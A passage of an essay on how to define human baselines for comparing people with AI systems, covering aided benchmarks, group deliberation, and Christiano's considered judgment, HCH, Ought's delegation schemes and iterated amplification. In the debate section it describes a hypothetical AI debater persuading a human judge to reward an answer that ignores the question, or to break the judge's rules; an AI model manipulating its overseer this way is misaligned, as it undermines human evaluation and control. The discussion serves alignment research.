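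The automatic endorsement condition is more awkward for human standards. In Clark and Chalmers's account, Otto's unquestioning trust makes the notebook more fully his. If he trusted a chatbot the same way, he would no longer be judging, and his answers would show only what the chatbot outputs. The past endorsement condition probably explains the difference. Otto can accept his notes without checking because he checked them when he wrote them, whereas someone who accepts a chatbot's answer on sight has never examined it. If a human standard is meant to keep people's judgment in control, past endorsement deserves more weight than Clark and Chalmers gave it.

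### How aids and training move human baselines

A human baseline is the score people get on a test, which researchers compare with an AI system's score. One of the best-known baselines comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. People who had, or were working towards, a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could use anything on the web except AI assistants and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. There was no comparison group without web access, so one can't tell how much of the nine-point gain over guessing came from searching.

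GPQA is no longer a useful contest between people and machines. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes it as clearly saturated, and LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects published scores, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 96.4%. A non-expert who copied that model's answers would get the same score, which is a good reason to exclude AI assistants from a test of what non-experts can find out.

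The human scores given alongside these results are less reliable than they seem. Most recent results use the Diamond subset, 198 of the hardest questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists human scores on this subset as 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those figures come from the wider collection. On Diamond questions, the original experts scored about 81% and the non-experts about 22%, which is worse than guessing. Rein and colleagues had picked questions where the experts agreed with the official answer, sometimes only after reading an explanation, and where most non-experts had failed. This selection widened the gap between the two scores. When OpenAI recruited new experts for the same questions in 2024, they scored about 70%. A model that scored 75% would therefore have beaten the new experts but not the original ones.

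Training can change a human baseline as much as tools can. Lampinen reanalyzed Lakretz and colleagues' human data on nested sentences and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest ones at the start of the session. People can therefore process such sentences after some training, but the same people may not have been able to shortly before.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that the baselines were generally neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support the comparisons readers draw from them, and provided a checklist for designing a baseline, recruiting people, running the test and reporting it. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should likewise state how many people took part and what resources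 they had, or explain why there is no human comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models against that standard and found noticeable gaps.

A natural remedy is to give people and AI systems the same aids. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend this as a minimum in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring general intelligence, but they also explain why it isn't enough. If an AI system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures only how well it searches. Letting people search too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. They prefer to test AI systems as a whole, including their built-in tools, and admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

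### When the human baseline uses AI

Some AI systems can call on other AI models, as Burnell and colleagues note. If people get the same tools, including those models, the human baseline partly measures AI.

One way to limit the problem is to let the AI aid do only work that the test isn't meant to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to measure how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they program. In each of eight machine learning tasks, a Researcher described experiments in words, and a Coder wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The Researcher was either a person or the model under test. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether the Researcher was a person or a model. Each Researcher had 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall.

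Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt at each as the baseline. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before they began. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computation each side needed to reach a score s:

multiplier = (computation the expert needed to reach s) / (computation the model needed to reach s)

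Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so s is the worse of the two final scores. If an expert took 40 hours to reach s and a model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

This result is easier to interpret than most because the design allows an aid that computes but forbids one that judges. The shared aid may still suit one side better, since models might write instructions that another model follows easily, and some experts might notice more if they wrote their own code. To check whether the division of labor held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its multiplier barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.80. Letting the experts do both jobs would answer the same question for people. An average human attempt also cost far more than an attempt by Opus 5.5, at $9,123 compared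 with $282.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) let human participants use AI for the work being tested. Its seven tasks involve building an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices or rebooks airline passengers. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, using Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Opus 4.8. The study compared their results with those of agents that Opus 4.8 had built on its own. Averaged over the tasks, the human attempts scored 0.58 and the model's 0.54, and the model scored higher on three of the seven.

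The human baseline here is the score of a person working with Opus 4.8. Since the person can submit the model's work unchanged, the model alone should beat this baseline only by luck or where people make its work worse. A better model raises the baseline along with its own score, so even a very capable model might never look clearly superhuman.

The difference b − m measures what a person adds to the model, which an employer may care about. In AppSci-Bench, people got 83% of the relevant requirements from a simulated client, against 59% for Opus 4.8, which suggests that asking questions was part of their contribution. But the overall gap was small and could easily be noise, given two attempts per task and different software around the model in each case.

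Researchers are finding it harder to get an unaided baseline. In August 2025, METR began an experiment on how much AI tools speed up developers, who had to do some of their work without AI (METR, 2026). More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. METR concluded that its data had become unreliable and probably understated AI's benefit. The developers who remain don't mind working without AI, so a baseline drawn from them may not be typical.

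The same problem affects training data. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired online workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. A system trained on such summaries partly imitates earlier AI systems, even if everyone calls the data human. Naming one fixed model as the permitted aid, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, keeps the standard from shifting with each new release, though the answers are still aided.

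### Reasoning in groups

Other people can do everything an aid does, and they can also disagree without being asked. The benefit of such disagreement is easiest to see on a puzzle with a provable answer, such as the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Participants decide which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

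Moshman and Geil (1998) gave this task to 143 students in *Collaborative Reasoning*. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards. Of 20 groups of five or six students, 75% did. If a group succeeded only when it happened to contain someone who could solve the puzzle alone, one would expect a success rate of

1 − (1 − 0.09)ⁿ

which is 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six. The groups did far better, so discussion seems to have produced correct answers as well as spreading them. The calculation is shaky, because 9% of 32 is only three people. If the true rate for students alone were 25%, which those data barely allow, about 76% of groups of five would contain a solver.

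*On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) cites research in which groups reached the right answer although no member began with it. Ambardekar attributes this to people being poor at finding faults in their own arguments and much better at finding them in other people's. In one experiment, Trouche and colleagues presented participants' own arguments to them as someone else's, and more than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument. Letting a person deliberate with copies of themselves may therefore help them find faults in their arguments, although the copies would presumably share their blind spots.

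These successes come from questions where someone who sees the answer can show the others why it is right. When no one can do this, discussion often moves a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more, even when they gave their opinions anonymously, so they weren't merely being polite.

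Polarization can be reasonable. Suppose that six people each know two reasons for a treaty and one against it, all different and equally strong. Alone, each person has a net of one reason in favor. After they pool what they know, each has twelve reasons for and six against, a net of six in favor, so it makes sense for them to be more confident. Six people who lean against the treaty could pool their reasons just as sensibly, and the two groups could end up further apart. If the classmate could have joined either group, "the classmate's judgment after discussion" could refer to two different answers.

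Ambardekar argues that groups do better when their members differ in outlook, but not so much that they see one another as irrational or immoral. Ambardekar warns that differences that large risk a "backfire effect", in which contrary arguments entrench people's views. Wood and Porter looked for this effect on 52 political issues in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) and found hardly any sign of it when they gave people factual corrections. More often, people hear the other side and keep roughly the same views.

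### Months of argument about existential risk

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together people who disagreed and rewarded them for persuading one another. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. They could revise their forecasts as they went from answering alone, to discussing the questions in teams, to reading other teams' arguments.

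At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median figures were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts on AI. Months of discussion had brought the two sides little closer. Much of the exchange took place in writing online, so many participants may never have properly engaged with the best opposing arguments.

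*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a smaller follow-up, put more effort into that engagement. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were skeptical spent eight weeks reading, discussing the question with moderators and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

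The participants seemed to understand one another's arguments, and the questions that would be settled by 2030 explained little of their disagreement. The two sides were much closer on the next thousand years, over which skeptics gave a median chance of 30% to a very bad outcome from AI and worried participants gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast the world would change, and each side's view of that rested on a broad outlook that no single argument could overturn.

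The results so far don't favor either side. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored its short-term questions in 2025, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given an 8.6% chance. This happened in July 2025.

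In the tournament, who the forecaster was at the start mattered far more on this question than four months of other people's arguments. The designer of a human standard therefore has reason not to assume that discussion will bring people to the same view and make the choice of person unimportant.

### Whose judgment a group's answer is

A person who has changed their mind in a discussion may have understood a new argument, deferred to someone they trust, or given in. Only in the first case can they explain the new answer themselves. Researchers can test for understanding by separating the group and giving each member a new problem. Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues (2013) ran this test in *Teams Make You Smarter*, using the Wason task and a probability puzzle, and found that people who had worked in a team later did better alone. On problems of this kind, people keep at least some of what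 they learn in a group.

A group can also give an answer that most of its members reject. List and Pettit (2002) analyze such cases in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. For example, three classmates might agree to recommend a lecture only if its sources are sound and it is relevant to the thesis.

| | Sources sound? | Relevant? | Recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
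| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group recommends the lecture if it votes on each reason and then applies its own rule, but not if it votes on the recommendation directly. The group's answer can change this way even though all three classmates are consistent and none of them changes their mind. The voting procedure is therefore another deliberation condition when the standard is a group's answer. A designer who wants an individual's judgment can avoid the vote by letting the group talk and then asking one member for a private answer.

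Researchers often take the median forecast as the group's judgment, but this is a problem when opinion is split. Among the 22 participants in the follow-up on AI risk, if every skeptic was below every worried participant, the median would fall between the two camps, at a number nobody held. Adding two people from either camp would move the median into that camp's range, so the group's estimate of the risk could change by a large factor.

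## Recursive delegation: considered judgment and HCH

In recursive delegation, a person passes parts of a question to helpers, who may pass on parts in turn. If the helpers are all copies of that person, no one else's opinions enter the answer, which avoids the question of whose judgment a group's answer represents. The copies can also share work that would take one person years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used this idea in two definitions of a person's better judgment and in a training method meant to approximate them.

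### Considered judgment

Christiano began with the idea that if a designer had a function J that returned the right answer to any question, they could build a machine that queried J for what to do and then did it. The difficulty is defining "the right answer". His proposal relies on the fact that most questions depend on others. For example, how long a flight will take depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on each member. Anyone would estimate the flight time better if they first had good answers to these questions.

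Suppose a person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They also have an oracle that takes any other question Q′ and immediately returns the person's considered judgment about it, which is whatever they would have written if they had gone through the same process for Q′.

To make this precise, Christiano treats questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte, and the oracle as a function J from question files to answer files. Let R[Q; J] be the answer the person writes to Q after a few days with J available. Doing this for every possible question gives a new function, R[J]. It should be at least as good as J, since the person could always copy J's output. J reflects the person's considered judgment when

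J = R[J]

For every question, J already returns what the person would write after consulting J, so another round of the process would not change its answers.

It isn't obvious that any function satisfies this equation. For example, a person who receives a yes-or-no question might put the same question to J and write the opposite of its answer. Neither "yes" nor "no" then works, because the person's answer always differs from J's. Christiano's solution is to let J be random. If J returns "yes" with probability p, this person writes "yes" with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal when p is one half.

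Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a randomized J satisfying the equation always exists. With a single yes-or-no question, J is a number p between 0 and 1, and the person's behavior turns it into another number r(p) between 0 and 1. If r has no jumps, its graph crosses the unit square from the left side to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where r(p) = p. More generally, Brouwer proved that in any finite number of dimensions, a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. The one-gigabyte limit makes the number of possible questions and answers finite, so the possible choices of probabilities for J form such a set. The function R is continuous because a person can consult J only a limited number of times in a few days, so a tiny change in J's probabilities only slightly changes the chance of each final answer.

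The theorem doesn't guarantee only one solution. If a person always copies J's answer, then r(p) = p and every value of p is a solution. People can avoid this by asking only questions that eventually lead to ones they can answer unaided. For example, to find out whether White can force a win from a chess position, the person can list White's moves and ask J, for each one, whether White still wins with Black to play. The copies who answer do the same for Black's replies, and a copy who receives a checkmate reports it. Correct answers then pass back up from the checkmates to the original position. But chess positions can repeat, so unless the copies count the moves, two of them could each be waiting for the other's answer, and almost any answer would be consistent.

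### The same few days, replayed

Christiano holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so each call to J represents a replay of the same few days with a different question. This removes the variation that led the classmate to rate a lecture 7 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday. However, a person who has a cold during those days has it for every question. The person remembers nothing from the other replays and can learn from them only by asking J.

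The time budget and the choice of person matter even with unlimited helpers. Christiano grants that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child wouldn't think to ask the oracle "How should I approach this question?" An adult with a few seconds might think to ask, but wouldn't have time to use the reply. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that such limits are no longer decisive for an adult with a few days. If so, the exact number of days would matter less than it does for someone working alone, though the definition must still specify one.

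### HCH

Considered judgment gives the person days of time and a full set of tools. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in 2016, reduced the idea to delegation alone. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult an imitation of himself, who can consult another, and so on. Christiano named this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it had plenty of problems but was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

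Suppose the classmate from the lecture example has only 15 minutes per consultation, where a consultation is one time-limited session of work by one person or imitated person. That is far too little time to trace the lecturer's sources, but the classmate could ask one imitation to list the main claims and others to check one claim each. An imitation checking a claim about grain harvests could ask another whether the cited table contains the figure. If these checks go well, the classmate learns that several claims have no support and writes 3, the rating that previously took six hours to reach. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard questions in general can be solved this way.

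Some readers wondered how the process could end. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh must do so too. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody does any work. But Hugh can answer the easy questions and split up the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it with lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy working on A might want three smaller lemmas, and a copy who receives one of those might prove it and send back the proof. Hugh can also pass along a record of how the question has been divided, so that copies notice if A depends on B and B on A.

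Under Vaniver's strategy, copies in different branches can't see one another's work, so they may prove the same lemma thousands of times. The strategy also shows how much depends on Hugh's approach to a question. In the same amount of time, he could produce either an endless tower or a proof, so a designer has to give him a strategy or trust him to find one. If Hugh's questions can lead back to themselves, HCH has more than one solution, as considered judgment does, and Christiano concedes that designers would have to do some work to rule out bad ones.

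### One name for many standards

The definition of HCH doesn't specify who Hugh is or how long he has. In another comment on the post, Rafael Harth therefore describes HCH as a family of schemes with subscripts h and t, where h is the person and t is the time each copy has to think. Time stops for a person while their helpers work, so waiting doesn't count toward t. HCH for a historian of China with three days per consultation is a different standard from HCH for a first-year student with 30 seconds, and the two may give different ratings for the same lecture. Harth thinks it is unclear whether an hour per consultation would be enough for superhuman answers, whoever the person was.

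Any finite version also needs a limit on how many questions each copy may ask and how many levels of copies there are. A commenter who writes as cousin_it asked what people could achieve with one day each, ten questions per person and ten levels. If everyone uses all their questions, the number of consultations is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

At a day each, this comes to about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree would be roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could pass one another references to stored information. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter wasn't convinced either, since one day is too short to become fluent in calculus.

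"Time budget" here could mean the single day each copy has or the three million years they have in total. The single day limits what any one copy can understand, because each copy starts fresh and has to grasp its piece of the problem within that day. The total limits how many pieces there can be. Reporting only one of these figures leaves the human standard underspecified.

### Versions that someone could build

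Nobody can run an infinite tree of perfect imitations, so Christiano also defines three versions that use real algorithms or markets.

| Version | Output | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| HCHᴾ | A prediction algorithm P's estimate of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ | Writes answers that P learns to predict |
| max-HCHᴬ | The output that a reinforcement learning algorithm A finds when it seeks the best evaluation from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ | Evaluates answers |
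| HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | A market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | Gives the answers that traders try to predict |

HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P would have to work out what an infinite tree of perfect imitations would write, and nobody could supply an example of the right answer. HCHᴾ only requires P to predict what a real person would write when able to consult P's current predictions. Its answers will generally be worse, but designers can collect examples of what that person writes.

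Christiano's design for approximating considered judgment shows how this could work. The algorithm keeps a log of questions and answers. When a new question arrives, it predicts the next entry 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time a real person answers a training question, which goes into the log with the answer. While working, the person can put sub-questions to the same system, and each of these has its own 1% chance of requiring a real person. If every person asks m sub-questions, the expected number of human sessions per question, T, satisfies

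T = 0.01(1 + mT)

With ten sub-questions each, T is about 0.011, or roughly one session for every 90 questions. With 100 or more, the equation has no finite solution, because each session triggers at least one more on average. If a person wrote a program that consulted the system a million times, the rate would have to be much lower than 1%.

The designer must also choose the training questions carefully. If the designer uses random files as questions, almost all of them will be meaningless, and the algorithm could fail on every sensible question with hardly any effect on its average accuracy. Christiano proposes having the algorithm generate questions like those people ask it while they work. The person then practices on the questions that delegation produces, which may be narrower and odder than those an outsider would ask.

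In max-HCHᴬ, the person evaluates an answer an algorithm has found. This change of instructions has large effects because people can often recognize a good answer they couldn't have written, but can also fall for a persuasive bad one. An earlier version of *Humans Consulting HCH* contrasts max-HCHᴬ with an algorithm that maximizes the score HCH itself would give. Christiano thought scores from HCH were much more likely to lead to good actions. But nobody can find out those scores, so ordinary methods can't train an algorithm on them.

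None of the three versions can be more capable than the algorithm or traders behind it. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match the underlying algorithm's abilities and that the other two probably couldn't. He also saw a tension between capability and safety. A cautious Hugh who refuses to rely on answers he can't check will get less done, but the result is more likely to reflect what he wants.

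### Helpers who remember

In the original definition, now often called weak HCH, each helper answers only one question. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which a person can ask the same helper follow-up questions. Messages in strong HCH can also contain pointers, which are references to stored information or to other helpers. For example, someone could ask two helpers to argue about a lecture's reliability and a third to list their arguments.

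Strong HCH makes the time budget harder to interpret. If Hugh has an hour but can return to one helper 500 times, that helper may think about the same problem for weeks, remembering everything so far. Hugh might then do best to stop dividing the question and keep asking the same helper to continue. The scheme would still technically be HCH, but the answer would mostly come from one long deliberation. A designer who chose short consultations for safety would also have to limit the number of follow-ups.

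### When the person writes something else

HCH outputs whatever the person would write, which may not answer the question. In an artificial example, Hugh is asked "What is the capital of France?" but knows that writing "42" will save the world and writing anything else will doom it. A perfect imitation of Hugh writes "42", which meets the human standard but doesn't answer the question.

Joe Collman gives a less artificial version of the problem in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. In debate, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that rewarding such answers will make the world better off. A judge who cares mainly about consequences has a reason to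 choose Bob, because the choice trains the systems and so affects their future answers. Collman is more than 99% confident that this is a problem for perfectly skilled debaters and judges of this kind, but much less sure how soon it would matter in practice.

One reader objected that a judge can use Bob's plan and still mark 4 as the correct answer. This objection is weaker against HCH, because a debate judge sees both answers, while someone consulting HCH sees only what the person at the top chooses to write. An answer that can be a gigabyte long has room for both "4" and the plan, but with a limit of 20 words the person has to choose. The permitted length of an answer is therefore also a deliberation condition.

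Collman considers several remedies. One is to choose a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, but a skilled debater might persuade the judge to break them, and Collman wouldn't want a system to inherit such inflexible values anyway. Another is to allow only yes-or-no answers, which would probably work in practice but would make many questions awkward or unsafe to ask. Collman considers the issue less clear-cut for HCH than for debate.

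Choosing a conscientious person who always answers what people ask would not settle the matter, because that record comes from a life with ordinary resources. With a billion helpers, the same person could work out far more of the consequences of each possible reply, and might find new and good reasons to depart from the question. A designer can instruct the person to stick to the question, but whether they obey depends on the person and on what their helpers tell them.

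### A worker with 15 minutes

Ought, a research organization that has run experiments on delegation, worked through the details for real people with a strict time limit. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task. An algorithm f(x, n) has to solve a task x with at most n calls to such workers. The simplest algorithm hands over the whole task and returns the reply:

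f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what one person can do in 15 minutes. To allow more time, the algorithm can call workers one after another and give each the previous worker's notes. With three calls, this is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts with an empty set of notes and knows that two calls remain. The next worker reads the resulting notes, adds to them and passes them to the last. The work can continue as long as calls remain, provided each worker can read the notes and write new ones within 15 minutes.

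With recursion, a worker can call further workers, each of whom can do the same, up to a total of n calls. As n grows without limit, this becomes HCH. Ought illustrates it with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker at the top asks three sub-questions:

- What is 300 × 5019? A helper returns 1,505,700.
- What is 50 × 5019? A helper returns 250,950.
- What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? A helper returns 1,761,669.

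The worker then submits 1,761,669. Each helper sees only their own sub-question and could have split it further. For example, the helper who multiplied 300 by 5019 might have asked someone else for 3 × 5019 and added two zeros.

These arrangements show why total working time is not enough to specify a standard. Forty-five minutes of work could come from one person thinking alone, three people working in turn from notes, or one person with two helpers. In the first case, the person remembers what they considered and rejected. In the second, each person has only the notes from earlier work, and in the third, the helpers may not know what the whole task is.

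Recursion still fails on tasks whose materials are too large to read. Nobody can sort a list of a million items if they must first receive the whole list, so Ought adds pointers. The top worker could ask "What is [300] × [5019]?", and the helper would see only "What is #1 × #2?" The helper can open either pointer to see the number, or pass it on unopened in a question such as "Is #1 equal to 1?" In the same way, someone could summarize a book by reading only a few sentences and sending other workers pointers to the rest.

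With pointers and either notes or recursion, the scheme can carry out any computation that a computer can. Each worker could, for example, perform one step of a simple universal machine. But the workers would have to follow the right program, and people with 15 minutes each might not know what that program is for a question such as how to invest $100,000 to do the most good, which is one of Ought's examples of a task worth solving.

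A limit on calls also needs a rule for sharing them out. In Ought's scheme, each worker has a budget and decides how much of it a helper may use. A worker with ten calls might let a helper use up to four, and if the helper uses three, the worker has seven left. The worker must therefore judge how hard a sub-question is before anyone has tried it, which someone answering alone never has to do in this form.

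### Whether the clock runs while helpers work

In the definitions of considered judgment and HCH, help arrives instantly. Real helpers take time, so Ought had to decide whether a worker's 15 minutes should run while the helpers work. If the clock runs, the top worker's 15 minutes limit the whole tree, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Suppose the helper who multiplies 300 by 5019 takes ten minutes. The top worker then has five minutes left for the other sub-questions and the final answer, and a helper who also needed help would have even less.

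Ought lists three ways around the problem. The simplest is to pause the clock during each sub-question, but a worker who waits an hour for a reply can spend that hour thinking about the task. The worker would then have 75 minutes instead of 15, and a successful result would no longer show what people can do in 15 minutes.

Another way is to pause the clock and bring in a different person after each reply. One worker asks for 300 × 5019, a second reads the result and asks for 50 × 5019, and so on. Nobody gets extra thinking time, but any thoughts the first worker didn't write down are lost. Ought thinks this is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes, and prefers it to the alternatives. The loss seems small for multiplication, where the sub-questions make the plan obvious, but it would be larger if the first worker had only a vague sense that something was wrong with an argument.

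In the last option, the worker writes a simple program in advance that combines the replies, such as "add these three numbers". The worker can then leave, so there is no waiting time to count. But they can't change their mind after seeing the replies. If a helper reports that the question rests on a mistake, the program can't use the report. This is awkward because Ought's general instruction to workers is to return whatever would most help the person who asked, which is sometimes a warning rather than a number.

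An imitation running on a computer could avoid the problem, since a designer can pause the program and resume it later in exactly the same state. This is how Harth's t can exclude waiting time. Experiments with people can't test this condition directly, so they test a version in which notes stand in for memory.

Using people also makes it harder to keep the setting the same for every worker. Ought suggests that workers could look things up on Google or Wikipedia as long as the information changes slowly compared with the length of the task. Conversations with a user are harder to handle because each message changes the situation for every other worker. Ought proposes either letting only one worker at a time send messages or restarting the whole tree after each reply with a transcript of the conversation so far. This problem does not arise in considered judgment, because every copy lives through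 the same days in a separate replay.

### Iterated amplification

Even a modest tree of real workers is expensive, and a large one is impossible. Iterated amplification trains a model to give the answers that such a tree would give, without ever building the tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the model X and the human expert H. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H working with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks a sub-question Q₁ and gets an answer A₁ from X. After k rounds of this, H writes a final answer A. The record of the session is

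(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

X then learns to predict A directly from Q. At first, X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions that H can answer without help. Once X can answer those, H can use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. H with several copies of X stays slightly more capable than X alone, so the answers X is trained to predict keep improving as X does.

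Training needs far more sessions than a person could sit through, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to imitate H's choices of sub-questions and final answers. H′ and X together produce most of the training data. H′ has an easier task than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But H's choices depend on X's answers, which change throughout training, so H has to keep supplying new examples.

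The 2018 experiments tried this on five toy tasks. In each, X received a set of facts, such as a list of links in a network, and had to answer questions about those facts.

| Task | Example of a question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Halve k and ask twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Ask for the values of the other two | 6,000 |
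| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | Find a point nearer the labeled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate two points? | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

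In the shuffling task, for example, H finds where 13 rounds take an item by asking X where six rounds take it, asking X where six more rounds take it from there, and looking up the final round. H can work out two or three rounds without X's help by looking up each one. After X has learned to answer questions about two or three rounds, H can use X's answers to work out four to seven rounds, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. Longer chains were slightly less accurate, because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers at the level below.

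Christiano and colleagues compared the method with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though each question took about twice as much computation. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed only thousands or tens of thousands of calls to H, because learning to split these questions is much easier than learning to answer them.

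In all five tasks, H was a hard-coded algorithm. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. A hard-coded algorithm has no time limit and makes no errors in interpreting sub-questions or following instructions. The experiments therefore show that the training loop can work when every human condition is perfect, but not how it would work with a tired person who has 15 minutes.

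They also used questions with known answers, which made the results easy to check, but the method is meant for questions without them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transport system. H might ask about costs, likely use and risks, and each question can be divided further. But to combine the answers, H has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh cheap fares against shorter waits. There is no external score for a good design, so X has to learn H's values from how H combines the answers. X learns whichever weighting H used during training, even if H would weigh the risks differently after a week's thought or with instructions to consider future residents.

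Christiano and colleagues argue that delegation needn't be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do only slightly better than one, X can still learn from them. The mix of training questions matters more, because it must cover the sub-questions as well as the questions that users care about. The researchers could choose a suitable mix in advance for the toy tasks, but for transport planning they would have to discover what people ask when breaking the problem down.

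The trained model, X, answers in one go. Problems are divided into sub-questions only during training, and X may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But part of the case for a human standard was that people could follow each step. With iterated amplification, people can follow the steps during training, but afterwards they can only hope that the model's answers match those the steps would have produced.

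### Which conditions each scheme settles

In the table, "open" means that the definition works with any choice, so a designer still has to make one.

| Condition | Considered judgment | HCH | Ought's scheme | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One person, restarted from the same state | One person, choice open | Many workers standing in for one | An expert; an algorithm in the 2018 tests |
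| Time budget | A few days per question | Open | 15 minutes per consultation | Open |
| Aids | Ordinary tools, including programs and experiments | Open | Notes and pointers; others optional | Small parts of the material, on request |
| Company | Friends allowed, choice open | Open | None beyond messages in the tree | Open |
| Delegation | Instant help from copies, as much as time allows | Instant help from copies, amount open | Up to n calls in all | k sub-questions to the current model |
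| Instructions | Write an answer; method open | Open | Return what most helps whoever asked | Ask useful sub-questions and combine the answers |
| Setting | The same days every time | Open | A shared layout for each task; otherwise open | Open |

HCH has the shortest definition and the one that looks most exact, but it also has the most open entries. Christiano claims that HCH is easy to specify precisely, which is true of the recursion. But two designers could accept the full definition, choose different people, times and instructions, and build systems that disagree the way Systems A and B did about the error-filled lecture.

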